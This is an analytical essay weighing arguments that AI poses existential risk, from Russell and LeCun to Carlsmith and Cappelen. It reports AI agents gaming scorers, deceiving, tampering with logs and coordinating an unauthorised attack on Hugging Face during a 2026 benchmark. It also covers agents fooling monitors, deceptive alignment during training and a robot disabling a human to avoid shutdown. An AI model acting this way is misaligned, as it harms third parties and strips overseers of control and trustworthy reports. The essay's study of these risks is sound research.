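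Better models still cheat. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves) "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" on hard tasks, some of them egregious, to finish the task or to look as if they had. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of an earlier METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, and about 25 of the 44 incidents of misbehaviour that METR analysed involved deception. Both figures are second-hand, and the 25 out of 44 isn't a rate for ordinary use, because METR was looking at cases that had already gone wrong.

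The most serious case so far took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

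METR's investigators concluded in an August 2026 report that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's early account, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the inquiry for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, summarised its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the benchmark. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

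The inquiry has some weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and one reader of the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation* criticised the company for imposing extremely restrictive terms on their access. The investigators had to infer the agents' motives largely from transcripts, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined had been spoofed. This is a reason for caution about any one agent's motives, but much less of a reason to doubt the general account, which rests on the conduct of hundreds of agents over several days.

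These cases confirm the first premise. The people who built ExploitGym wanted to measure cybersecurity skill, but they specified a score, and the agents put great effort into exploiting the gap between the two. The cases also fit the second premise, since Hugging Face's security did not affect the score and the agents sacrificed it. They give some support to the third, because the agents sought access and information only as a means to a higher score.

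It is less clear where the agents' objective came from. Developers had probably trained them by rewarding results, and the agents learned to get results by any available route. But nobody has established this yet, and METR has called for investigations into how such motives arise from training and from the conditions in which the agents work. A test of hacking may also encourage agents to think that hacking is welcome. It would be stranger, and worse, if agents doing a company's accounts had behaved the same way. A single fixed objective common to all 1,200 agents also doesn't easily explain why one of them noticed what another was doing, judged it malicious and refused to take part.

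The incident also supports one premise of a different argument. Karnofsky had to assume that large numbers of AI copies could coordinate, and several hundred did so here, even though their developers had tried to keep them apart. But they were cooperating to pass a test, and it is much easier to agree on that than on what to do with the world.

None of this tests whether a misspecified objective would lead to catastrophe. METR said in its June report that it wasn't aware of any agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July attack came after that report and was far more serious than the boat race example, but the apparent motive was still a score. For Russell's conclusion to follow, an AI would have to pursue its objective across the whole world, endanger something people can't live without, and keep going when people tried to stop it.

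So far, people can find out what agents are doing and correct it, at least some of the time. METR found that the most advanced models do their hard thinking in ordinary language, so developers who read that reasoning have a good chance of catching misbehaviour. Monitoring systems in use had caught many harmful actions, though their quality varied and agents could disable or fool some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more hopeful result depends on people keeping this ability to intervene. Russell's fourth premise is that people will lose it once machines make much better decisions than they do. The misbehaviour studied so far can't show whether he is right, because people were able to detect it.

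## Did the misspecified-objective argument escape the charge?

Most machines with faulty objectives do only limited damage. The boat in CoastRunners went round in circles, and OpenAI's agents attacked one company. To get from "the objective is wrong" to "humanity loses control", Russell's argument needs at least six further claims:

1. The system really optimises the objective that people gave it.
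2. It can act widely enough to endanger everyone.
3. What the objective leaves out matters enormously.
4. Nobody catches the error in time.
5. The system resists correction.
6. People deploy it anyway.

Each of these resembles something in the classic argument.

| Added premise | Closest premise in the classic argument | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The system optimises the objective it has from people | Orthogonality | Orthogonality says which goals are possible, not which goal a system will have |
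| It can act widely enough | Superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage | Many systems could have the power between them |
| What the objective omits matters enormously | The AI's goals leave out most of what people care about | One omission may be enough, or may be harmless |
| Nobody catches the error in time | Fast takeoff and the treacherous turn | People may have years, and must still miss it |
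| The system resists correction | Instrumental convergence | Hardly at all |
| People deploy it anyway | The treacherous turn, which fools the makers | People may know about the fault and go ahead for profit |

Some of these are explicit. Russell writes of machines operating "on a global scale with superhuman capabilities", and his coffee robot illustrates resistance to correction. He says less about why people would miss the fault while the machine was still weak, or why they would release the machine if they noticed.

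If each of the six claims were 80% likely and they were independent, all six would hold about 26% of the time, not much more than the 21% for seven such premises. But the claims aren't independent, because a machine that makes far better decisions than people will probably also be good at hiding its faults and resisting correction. If that raises the probability of claims 4 and 5 to 95% each, the chance that all six hold rises to about 37%. If the machine's decisions are only slightly better than people's, both claims become less likely. So the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff or a single AI, but it relies heavily on something close to superintelligence.

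### Would a few safeguards be enough?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell allowed that there might be reasonable objections to his view, but added, "I have yet to see such an objection" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, 2020). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun offered one at about the time the book came out, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that animals want to survive because natural selection gave them the instinct, but that AI didn't evolve, so its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They noted that male elephants fight for dominance while the females cooperate, and suggested that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

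They concluded that even in the worst case robots would stay under our command. This doesn't follow, because a machine that serves whatever goal we set is safe only if we set a good one. Their example of a good goal is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people, but Asimov wrote stories about robots that misinterpreted his laws.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the argument that followed. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. The agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best plan for fetching the coffee must include pressing the button, however small the chance of interference,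 and that nobody could answer the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human intervenes. The robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button.

Zador questioned whether this was the best plan, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button creates a 5% chance that somebody stops the robot in revenge, its expected reward falls to 0.95 and it does better to leave the human alone. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right about his own example, which shows that a machine without emotions or a survival instinct can have a reason to attack someone. But the example depends on the attack having no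 bad consequences for the robot, so it can't show how often real machines would have such a reason.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, made this complaint about both sides in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He often agreed with Russell, but thought both sides should have argued about how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a system learns to seek power.

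LeCun instead answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, as if they had built a car without brakes. In the coffee example, the robot gains only 0.01 by removing the human, so a penalty of 0.02 for hurting anyone would prevent that, but it would not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door, which also gains 0.01 and hurts nobody. Zador suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing people, and Russell pointed out that this is one of the things he wants to prevent. The designers would have to penalise every way of keeping people from interfering, which brings back the problem of writing a complete objective. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said that there were too many caveats to add them all, and that companies would be under pressure to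 make money from AI before they had got it right.

LeCun relied partly on foresight, but he also expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, and wanted a way to change objectives quickly when problems appeared. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and was fortunate to be able to reset it.

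The Facebook case supports both men. It shows that a company will deploy a powerful system with a bad objective, which LeCun had said would take extraordinary stupidity. It also shows that people noticed and corrected the error, and that the software did not resist.

Russell's better example of resistance was the fossil-fuel industry. LeCun had claimed that an existential threat has to be designed as one. Russell replied that nobody designed companies to cause climate change, which many consider an existential or near-existential threat. Yet oil companies, he said, foresaw global warming five decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. This is a good answer to the claim about design, but weaker evidence about machines, because the people running those companies already had money, lawyers and political allies.

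LeCun also proposed building specialised machines to police the others, and thought the police machines would always win if they had similar computing resources. But the police machines would need correct objectives too. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, understood Russell to be worried that defensive robots would bring weapons into the problem.

By the end, LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system whose objective was bad, impossible to change *and* powerful enough to threaten humanity. He had therefore largely granted Russell's best-supported claim, that people specify objectives badly, but was disputing the claims about power, detection and resistance.

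LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their task without regard to any objective. This was a fair description of most AI in 2019, but it doesn't fit agents like the ones that spent days attacking Hugging Face.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1% risk of extinction is well below the 1% threshold this discussion has used for "possible", but in a population of eight billion it means an expected eight million deaths. If Bengio was right, much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, and the premises mattered less than either side thought.

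### Would a clever machine know what we meant?

Zador and LeCun expected people to supply the safeguards, while other critics expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to have its own. David Leslie criticised *Human Compatible* in *Nature*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), objected to Russell's example of a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by reducing the human population to zero. She found it odd that a machine with superhuman wisdom and social skill should lack common sense.

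In her view, human intelligence is a single integrated system, and nobody can strip out the emotions, desires and sense of self and keep the rest. A machine with general intelligence would likewise develop its goals along with its other qualities, by living in human society. Common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She said she couldn't prove this.

Mitchell also doubted that a thinking machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. She borrowed an argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who pointed out that our neurons do complex calculations but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking computer might have no better access to its own circuits. That may be true, but it could still use a calculator, as we do.

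Her point about common sense has held up better than many people expected, since OpenAI's o3 could tell that its users didn't want it to cheat. But it still cheated. An AI system, like a con artist, can understand very well what people want and still act against their wishes.

Russell's reply to Brooks, that a machine disregards harms outside its objective, doesn't fully answer Mitchell. Russell assumes that people gave the machine its objective, and Mitchell denies that they could. But she also says that people couldn't easily *align* such a machine's goals, which is close to what worries Russell. Growing up among other people gives most of us tolerable values, but it has also produced tyrants who had common sense.

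Pinker had seemed to accept orthogonality in *Enlightenment Now* and then to deny it. In a podcast conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he accepted it outright, saying that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". He added that reasoning can still lead an agent towards morality. He argued that anyone who needs to persuade others can't get away with saying that only his own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you".

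Pinker specified that this argument applies when our interests depend on how others treat us. A machine strong enough to take what it needs wouldn't depend on us, so the argument is least reassuring in the case Russell fears most.

In the same conversation, Russell noted that economics, statistics and control theory all take an agent's objective as given, yet people's preferences change as they grow up. He asked why a rational agent would go through a process that changes its objectives, when it can then expect to fail at its current ones. The puzzle matters for LeCun's plan to keep updating objectives, because a machine that is good at pursuing a fixed objective has the same reason to prevent an update. The plan therefore needs machines that won't try to prevent updates, or that are too weak to succeed.

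The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) made the objection about understanding more precise. They argued that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. But the claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape our control seems to require *general* intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether an end is worth pursuing. If the premises use different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if they use the same sense, Müller and Cannon think at least one is false.

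One reply is that a machine could examine its goals and still settle on terrible ones, as people have. Some philosophers also doubt that there are moral truths for it to discover. Another reply is that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough. Russell judges a machine's decisions by its own objective, so he uses the instrumental sense throughout and doesn't equivocate. He still has to show that a machine with this sort of intelligence could defeat people, which is the claim about power again. Müller and Cannon said only that they had looked for a sound argument and not found one, and that they could be wrong.

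### Could developers build it by mistake?

Garfinkel dismissed the idea that a smart enough machine would know better than to make paperclips. He accepted orthogonality as a claim about what is possible. But in the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he objected that it suggests a misleading picture of AI development, in which one group makes machines more and more intelligent while another races to find the right goals to put into them.

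He argued that engineers usually shape ability and goals in the same process. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and cuts off the current. Making the strip gives the thermostat both its "goal" of a steady temperature and the ability to maintain one. Likewise, a machine-learning system starts out behaving more or less at random, and feedback gradually makes it both more competent and more recognisably goal-directed.

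His main example was a robot that cleans houses. If developers reward it only for removing dust, it will throw away dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. They can add rules about what to throw out, but no simple line of code captures the difference between rubbish and a keepsake. So they can't sell a cleaning robot until they have found a better way to convey what they want, such as having it learn from human feedback. They will notice this problem long before they have what he called "a superintelligent dust destroyer".

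If Garfinkel is right, poor alignment would itself delay the machines people want to use, so people wouldn't have to solve alignment by a deadline set by progress in capability. He thought this applied to general systems too, because a robot that shops, answers email and plans military operations still has to do each of these acceptably.

He made a similar point about the literal-minded machines in *Superintelligence*, which obey an English command to make people happy in some horrible way. Developers who train a system to follow commands will use examples of people responding sensibly, or will reward the system for responses they like. It is hard to see how that would produce a machine that takes every request literally. (Matthew Barnett later turned a related point into a charge against proponents.)

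This is the best objection to the claim that nobody would catch the error in time, but Garfinkel also identified where the objection is weakest. He described an "unhappy valley" in which alignment methods are good enough to make a system look right but not to make it right. His example was an AI that plans cities. A torn cushion is obvious, but the harm from a subtly bad city plan may take decades to appear. Somebody might also deliberately build a powerful system with a narrow objective that no sane person would choose.

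Deployment may not require very good alignment either. Many companies would be glad to have an agent that does what its users intend 99% of the time, though over a million tasks it would go wrong 10,000 times. METR's finding that agents routinely overreach on hard tasks suggests that companies do use systems with known faults of this kind. The finding doesn't show that they would use one they thought might kill people.

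Pinker thought people wouldn't deploy dangerous AI, because advanced societies have a "culture of safety". Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, so it is no reason for them to stop. He also cited Chernobyl and Fukushima, noting that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate in the years just before Chernobyl. He meant this as a warning to engineers who want the benefits of AI. But in that case people turned away from a profitable technology after a disaster far short of a global catastrophe, which counts against the premise that they would deploy dangerous AI anyway. Russell's answer works better if nobody survives the first serious AI accident, and to support that he needs the argument that humanity gets only one try.

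### Proponents give up the first premise

Garfinkel, like Mitchell, had questioned whether developers give a finished mind its objective. Some alignment researchers had by then dropped that assumption. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues set out the alternative in *Risks from Learned Optimization* in June 2019, some months before LeCun and Russell's exchange.

Hubinger and colleagues described training as a search in which an algorithm adjusts a system's parameters until the system scores well on the designers' objective, which they called the base objective. The search may produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They called such a system a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the mesa-objective. Training selects for good behaviour, so the two objectives need to lead to the same behaviour only in situations that come up in training, and can differ elsewhere.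 Hubinger and colleagues therefore divided the problem into *outer alignment*, writing down the right objective, and *inner alignment*, getting the system to adopt it. Russell's argument is mainly about outer alignment.

Garfinkel explained the idea to Lempel and colleagues with the usual analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, but people use contraception and sacrifice their lives for causes. One explanation is that our ancestors couldn't represent an abstract goal like passing on genes, so they evolved simpler goals, such as food and sex, which led to much the same behaviour at the time. Simple goals also take less thought to pursue, as nobody could get through the day if they had to work out how each small decision affects their descendants.

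Garfinkel wasn't sure how well the analogy carried over to machine learning. He pointed out that a system in unfamiliar conditions usually becomes incompetent, like a self-driving car that veers off an icy road, rather than skilfully pursuing something else. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later produced a clear example of the second behaviour in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the system often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as ever. The system had learned the wrong goal even though the objective correctly rewarded getting the coin.

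Hubinger and colleagues also described *deceptive alignment*. A system that has its own goal and understands that it is being trained has a reason to act as if it shared the designers' goal, so that training won't change its own. This is the treacherous turn again, except that the deception begins during training.

Garfinkel had two further doubts. First, a system might hold a crude goal only while it was too simple to represent the right one, so longer training, or training on situations chosen to expose the difference, might remove the problem. Second, he expected early systems to lie often and badly, as children do, so that people would catch them. Both doubts are about whether anyone catches the error, which is a separate premise regardless of how the error arose.

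Turner went further in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). He argued that reward in reinforcement learning is a number the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computation came before it, and that the system doesn't automatically want reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led it to do so, and the robot may end up valuing clean floors, carrying things to bins, or nothing we would call a goal.

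Turner denied only that systems pursue reward by default. OpenAI's agents put great effort into finding out how a scorer worked, so training can evidently produce something close to an interest in the score. But if Turner is right, nobody can infer a system's goals from its reward function alone, and the claim that a system optimises the objective people gave it needs evidence in each case.

This also limits some of the best technical support for Russell's argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about a robot that optimises its stated objective, and the coffee robot presses the button because that is the *optimal* plan. Neither result applies directly to a trained system that has learned a different goal, or that pursues its goal only roughly.

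### Fewer premises, or different ones?

The newer argument about learned goals has different premises from the older one, but not fewer. It no longer depends on people being bad at saying what they want, or on systems pursuing what people said. Instead, it depends on training producing systems with stable goals of their own, and on those goals differing from the intended ones in a way that survives further training. The other five claims on the list are unchanged, except that the third is now about what the learned goal leaves out. The system must still be powerful, the difference must matter enormously, and people must fail to catch it, fail to correct it and deploy the system anyway.

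Adding a second way for a machine to get a bad goal does strengthen the overall case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that designers specify a disastrous objective and, if they specify a good one, a 30% chance that training still instils a disastrous goal. The second route raises the chance of a disastrous goal from 30% to 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). But if there is only a 10% chance that the claims about power, detection, resistance and deployment all hold, the risk of catastrophe rises from 3% to about 5%, so critics who doubt those claims have little reason to change their minds.

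Instrumental convergence also needs a new argument. An agent that maximises one fixed objective has an obvious reason to stop people from switching it off, but an agent with a jumble of learned habits and preferences, some of which apply only in certain situations, may have a weaker reason or none. This makes Turner's distinction important, because it separates power-seeking that would be optimal from power-seeking that a system learns. Someone who relies on learned goals has to argue that training produces the kind of agent to which the original reasoning applies.

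Russell's version and the newer one both avoid the early critics' attacks on fast takeoff, unlimited intelligence and a single AI. They are still open to the charge of stacking assumptions, because each needs several uncertain claims to all be true, with claims about detection and resistance replacing Bostrom's claim about speed. Russell says explicitly that the AI must be very capable, but a reader who remembers only King Midas could easily miss the rest of the argument.

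The newer argument also creates difficulties for the optimists. LeCun thought machines would be easier to control than people because engineers can directly modify a machine's objective. But if the system has learned a different objective from the one in the code, changing the learned objective means retraining the system and hoping that it learns the new one. Russell wants machines that try to satisfy human preferences while being uncertain what those preferences are. His remedy has the same weakness, because designers would need a reliable way to give machines that goal.

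## How many premises do the shortest formal versions have?

In 2020, Garfinkel thought the blog posts were too thin, but he found their arguments more plausible. He told Lempel and colleagues that he didn't agree much with the more rigorous work. An argument that nobody has written out in detail is hard to test, because its defenders can answer almost any objection by saying they meant something slightly different.

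The philosopher David Chalmers later asked for a standard source for the argument that AI will be ruinous, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* replies that people's actual reason for expecting ruin "isn't a crisp deductive argument". They were persuaded by many pieces of evidence, and different pieces matter to different people. That is probably true of most beliefs about the future, but an outsider can't check somebody else's accumulated impressions. Several writers have tried to produce the kind of explicit argument Chalmers asked for.

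### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, military strategy or persuasion), make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

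| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
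| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%. He treated this figure as rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

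In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't be the whole reason, because the product of his probabilities is only about 8% even if the first premise is certain. He must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about catastrophes that the premises don't cover.

The premises don't include fast takeoff, unlimited intelligence or a single AI in control. APS systems needn't be better than people at everything, and the fifth premise is about power-seeking in aggregate, so many separate systems could together cause the catastrophe. The argument still relies on instrumental convergence, which is Carlsmith's reason for thinking that systems with bad objectives would seek power. It also relies on the claim that people won't correct the problem in time.

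Takeoff speed isn't one of his listed premises, but it still affects his numbers. He gives the fifth premise only 40% partly because a trillion dollars of damage needn't end in disempowerment, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". He gives the fourth only 65% partly because he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings. Someone who was sure of a fast takeoff might put the fourth at 90% and the fifth at 80%, which would raise the overall estimate from 5% to 14%.

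Carlsmith shares some of the critics' unease. He says the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

To check whether the number of premises had biased him, he rewrote the argument with three. He estimated a 65% chance that people would be able to build APS systems, a 35% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 20% chance that the dangerous ones would disempower humanity. The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is only a weak check, since he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking about the six premises. He also warned that a very short list can make it hard to see how many things have to be true.

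*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground but divides the argument more finely, listing as a separate precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

### Two premises that become four

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use two premises in *AI Survival Stories*: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper then describes four "survival stories" in which one of the premises is false. In a *technical plateau*, the science is too hard for anyone to build such systems. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In the *alignment* story, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us. In the *oversight* story, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us.

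Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the two premises become four things that have to go wrong. If each story has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6%. At 90% each it is about 66%, and at 10% each it is one in ten thousand. (Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist in this comparison thinks survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. In fact that is the ratio between their chances of destruction, and survival is only about three times likelier.)

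They argue that the risk is at least 5%. To put it below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save us if both plateaus failed. This calculation is useful for finding out what an optimist has to believe, but it doesn't show that the optimist is wrong, because 75% confidence isn't outlandish.

Cappelen and colleagues also want to shift the burden of proof. When critics call stories of destruction speculative, as they usually do, Cappelen and colleagues reply that stories of survival may be just as speculative. That is fair, but their argument has the same logical form as Carlsmith's. If a catastrophe requires six premises to be true, people escape it when any one is false, and Carlsmith restates his own argument that way in his appendix.

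Cappelen and colleagues call a system "extremely powerful" if it has the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. They don't require superintelligence, since millions of human-level AIs in charge of the economy and weapons might be enough, which is close to Karnofsky's argument. Their first premise therefore includes the whole dispute about whether AIs could defeat us.

In the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues also appeal to unlimited intelligence in their case against oversight. They point out that most safety measures depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. They add that AI may improve without limit, so the measures would have to become more and more reliable. Kelly would reject that second step. But Cappelen and colleagues also argue that small risks accumulate over a few thousand years, which doesn't seem to need that step. For instance, an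 independent risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a risk of about 63% over a thousand years.

The risk accumulates like this only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the total stays below 10% however many years pass. Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to keep creating dangers that existing safety methods can't handle. That may well happen for decades, but it could continue for thousands of years only if AI kept improving for that long.

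### What they conceded to their critics

In their replies to four critical papers, Cappelen and colleagues accepted a fifth survival story from Leonard Dung, in which there are many superhuman AIs and the aligned ones restrain the others. If that story also has a 50% chance of failing, the 6% estimate falls to 3%. Dung's more general point was that their estimate is only an upper bound, because any way of surviving they have overlooked would lower it.

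They agreed in principle, but doubted that they had overestimated by much. They compared the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party. The friend might have some other reason, but probably won't. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why people miss parties, but have no experience of civilisations surviving superhuman AI.

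Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound for the opposite reason. He describes only one kind of route to catastrophe, and power-seeking AIs could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. Dung suggested combining the two kinds of estimate. But Carlsmith's 5% and Cappelen and colleagues' 6% can't simply be used as the bottom and top of a range, because his estimate stops at 2070 and theirs continues for thousands of years.

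Another critic, Rory Svarc, argued that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, because countries have conflicting goals and don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues were sympathetic, but answered that countries deter each other only while their power is roughly comparable, and that people may be unable to deter vastly stronger AIs. So this part of their defence depends on AIs being much stronger than people, even though human-level AIs were supposed to be enough.

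Kate Vredenburgh asked about slow harms and about futures in which people survive in misery. Cappelen and colleagues admitted that their definition of existential risk leaves out permanent misery. It also leaves out a future in which AIs hold political power but people still run their private lives, which many proponents would count as a permanent loss of control. They described the four stories as one useful way to divide possible futures, not the only correct one.

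### Gaps between three steps

Writing for AI Impacts in August 2022, Katja Grace set out the case for AI risk in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future. She then listed the gaps she saw in this argument. She thought some could probably be filled, but said she didn't know how.

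One gap is in the word "goal-directed". A perfect utility maximiser always does whatever best serves its goal, so it has a reason to want control of everything. But the calculations are too hard for any physical system to be a perfect maximiser, and many systems could pursue a goal without coming close. Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts demand and plans strategy much as an executive would, but it doesn't develop nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brain, because nothing in its design inclines it to do so.

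Companies want AI that achieves things for them, which creates pressure towards some kind of goal-directedness. But if near-perfect maximisers cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will prefer a weaker kind of goal-directedness. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the kind companies want is the kind that makes most goals dangerous.

Grace also asks how close an AI's values have to be to ours, since people's values differ and most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace replies that one could call human faces fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks dreadful. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but AI systems that learned from photographs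 almost never do.

This is a good reply to anyone who imagines programmers writing down human values from memory. It is weaker if the AI searches for the outcome it rates highest. A system that searches for the picture it scores highest as a face, instead of producing a typical one, may find something no person would recognise as a face. Grace also allows that an AI might only pretend to share our values, and its real goals could then be almost anything.

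She adds that an AI needs long-term goals to be dangerous in this way. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend hours acquiring resources.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* later gave a four-line version. One line says that humans won't work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. Almost everything Grace says about values is a reason to doubt that single premise.

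### Chappell's ultra-minimal argument

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell tried to assume even less. His "ultra-minimal" argument assumes that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, and that we should allow at least a 1% chance that they will do so within a decade. He argues that if we can't be confident humanity would survive superintelligence, it is a credible near-term risk, and that we shouldn't neglect such risks when they threaten extinction or disempowerment. He concludes that the danger warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions.

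This version has no premise about how fast AI improves, how many AIs there are or what they want. Its conclusion is also the weakest of these. It doesn't establish even a 1% chance of catastrophe within the decade. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving by then, and a 10% chance of destroying us once it arrives, the risk over the decade is 0.1%. With billions of lives at stake, one can still think reducing that risk is worth some money and effort.

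Unusually, Chappell's argument depends on timing. Bostrom had said that his case didn't assume an imminent breakthrough, but Chappell's needs one to be at least slightly possible. One reader objected that current language models lacked abilities that superintelligence would require, and that an arbitrary decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing it. Chappell answered that a decade following extraordinary progress isn't arbitrary, and that saying there is a credible chance of something is different from saying it will happen. The reply is convincing, because it takes great confidence to put the chance of a new technology below 1% when large companies are trying to build it.

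The same reader found a more serious gap. A risk deserves money only if the money would reduce it, and the reader doubted that anyone could usefully study the safety of machines that didn't exist. Chappell would have to add a premise that research or regulation can reduce the risk.

He also relies on the claim that we can't be confident of surviving. Someone like Pinker, who is fairly confident, will want to know why not, and the answer will probably have to resemble Carlsmith's argument. The ultra-minimal argument is short partly because it addresses people who already doubt that superintelligence would be safe.

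### When is it a mistake to multiply?

In 2025 the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued against Yudkowsky and Soares by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. According to Harms's reply, the blogger gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training will leave them catastrophically misaligned, and a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods will then fail too. The blogger also gave a 40% chance that people wouldn't shut the AIs down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AIs could then defeat humanity. The product, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, is 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog didn't find this comforting and thought the world should be doing much more to prevent such a catastrophe.

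Harms replied that this was the *multiple-stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky's name for making an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. In the best-known example, from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about a 2% chance overall. According to Yudkowsky, people who reason like this don't adjust each stage's probability enough for the earlier stages having happened, overlook other routes to the same result, and tend to choose middling probabilities.

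Counting premises is a poor way to judge an argument. Someone who answers "50%" to every question gets a 25% risk from Cappelen and colleagues' two premises, 6% from their four survival stories, and under 2% from a list of six premises like Carlsmith's. The results differ only because each version divides the problem into a different number of parts.

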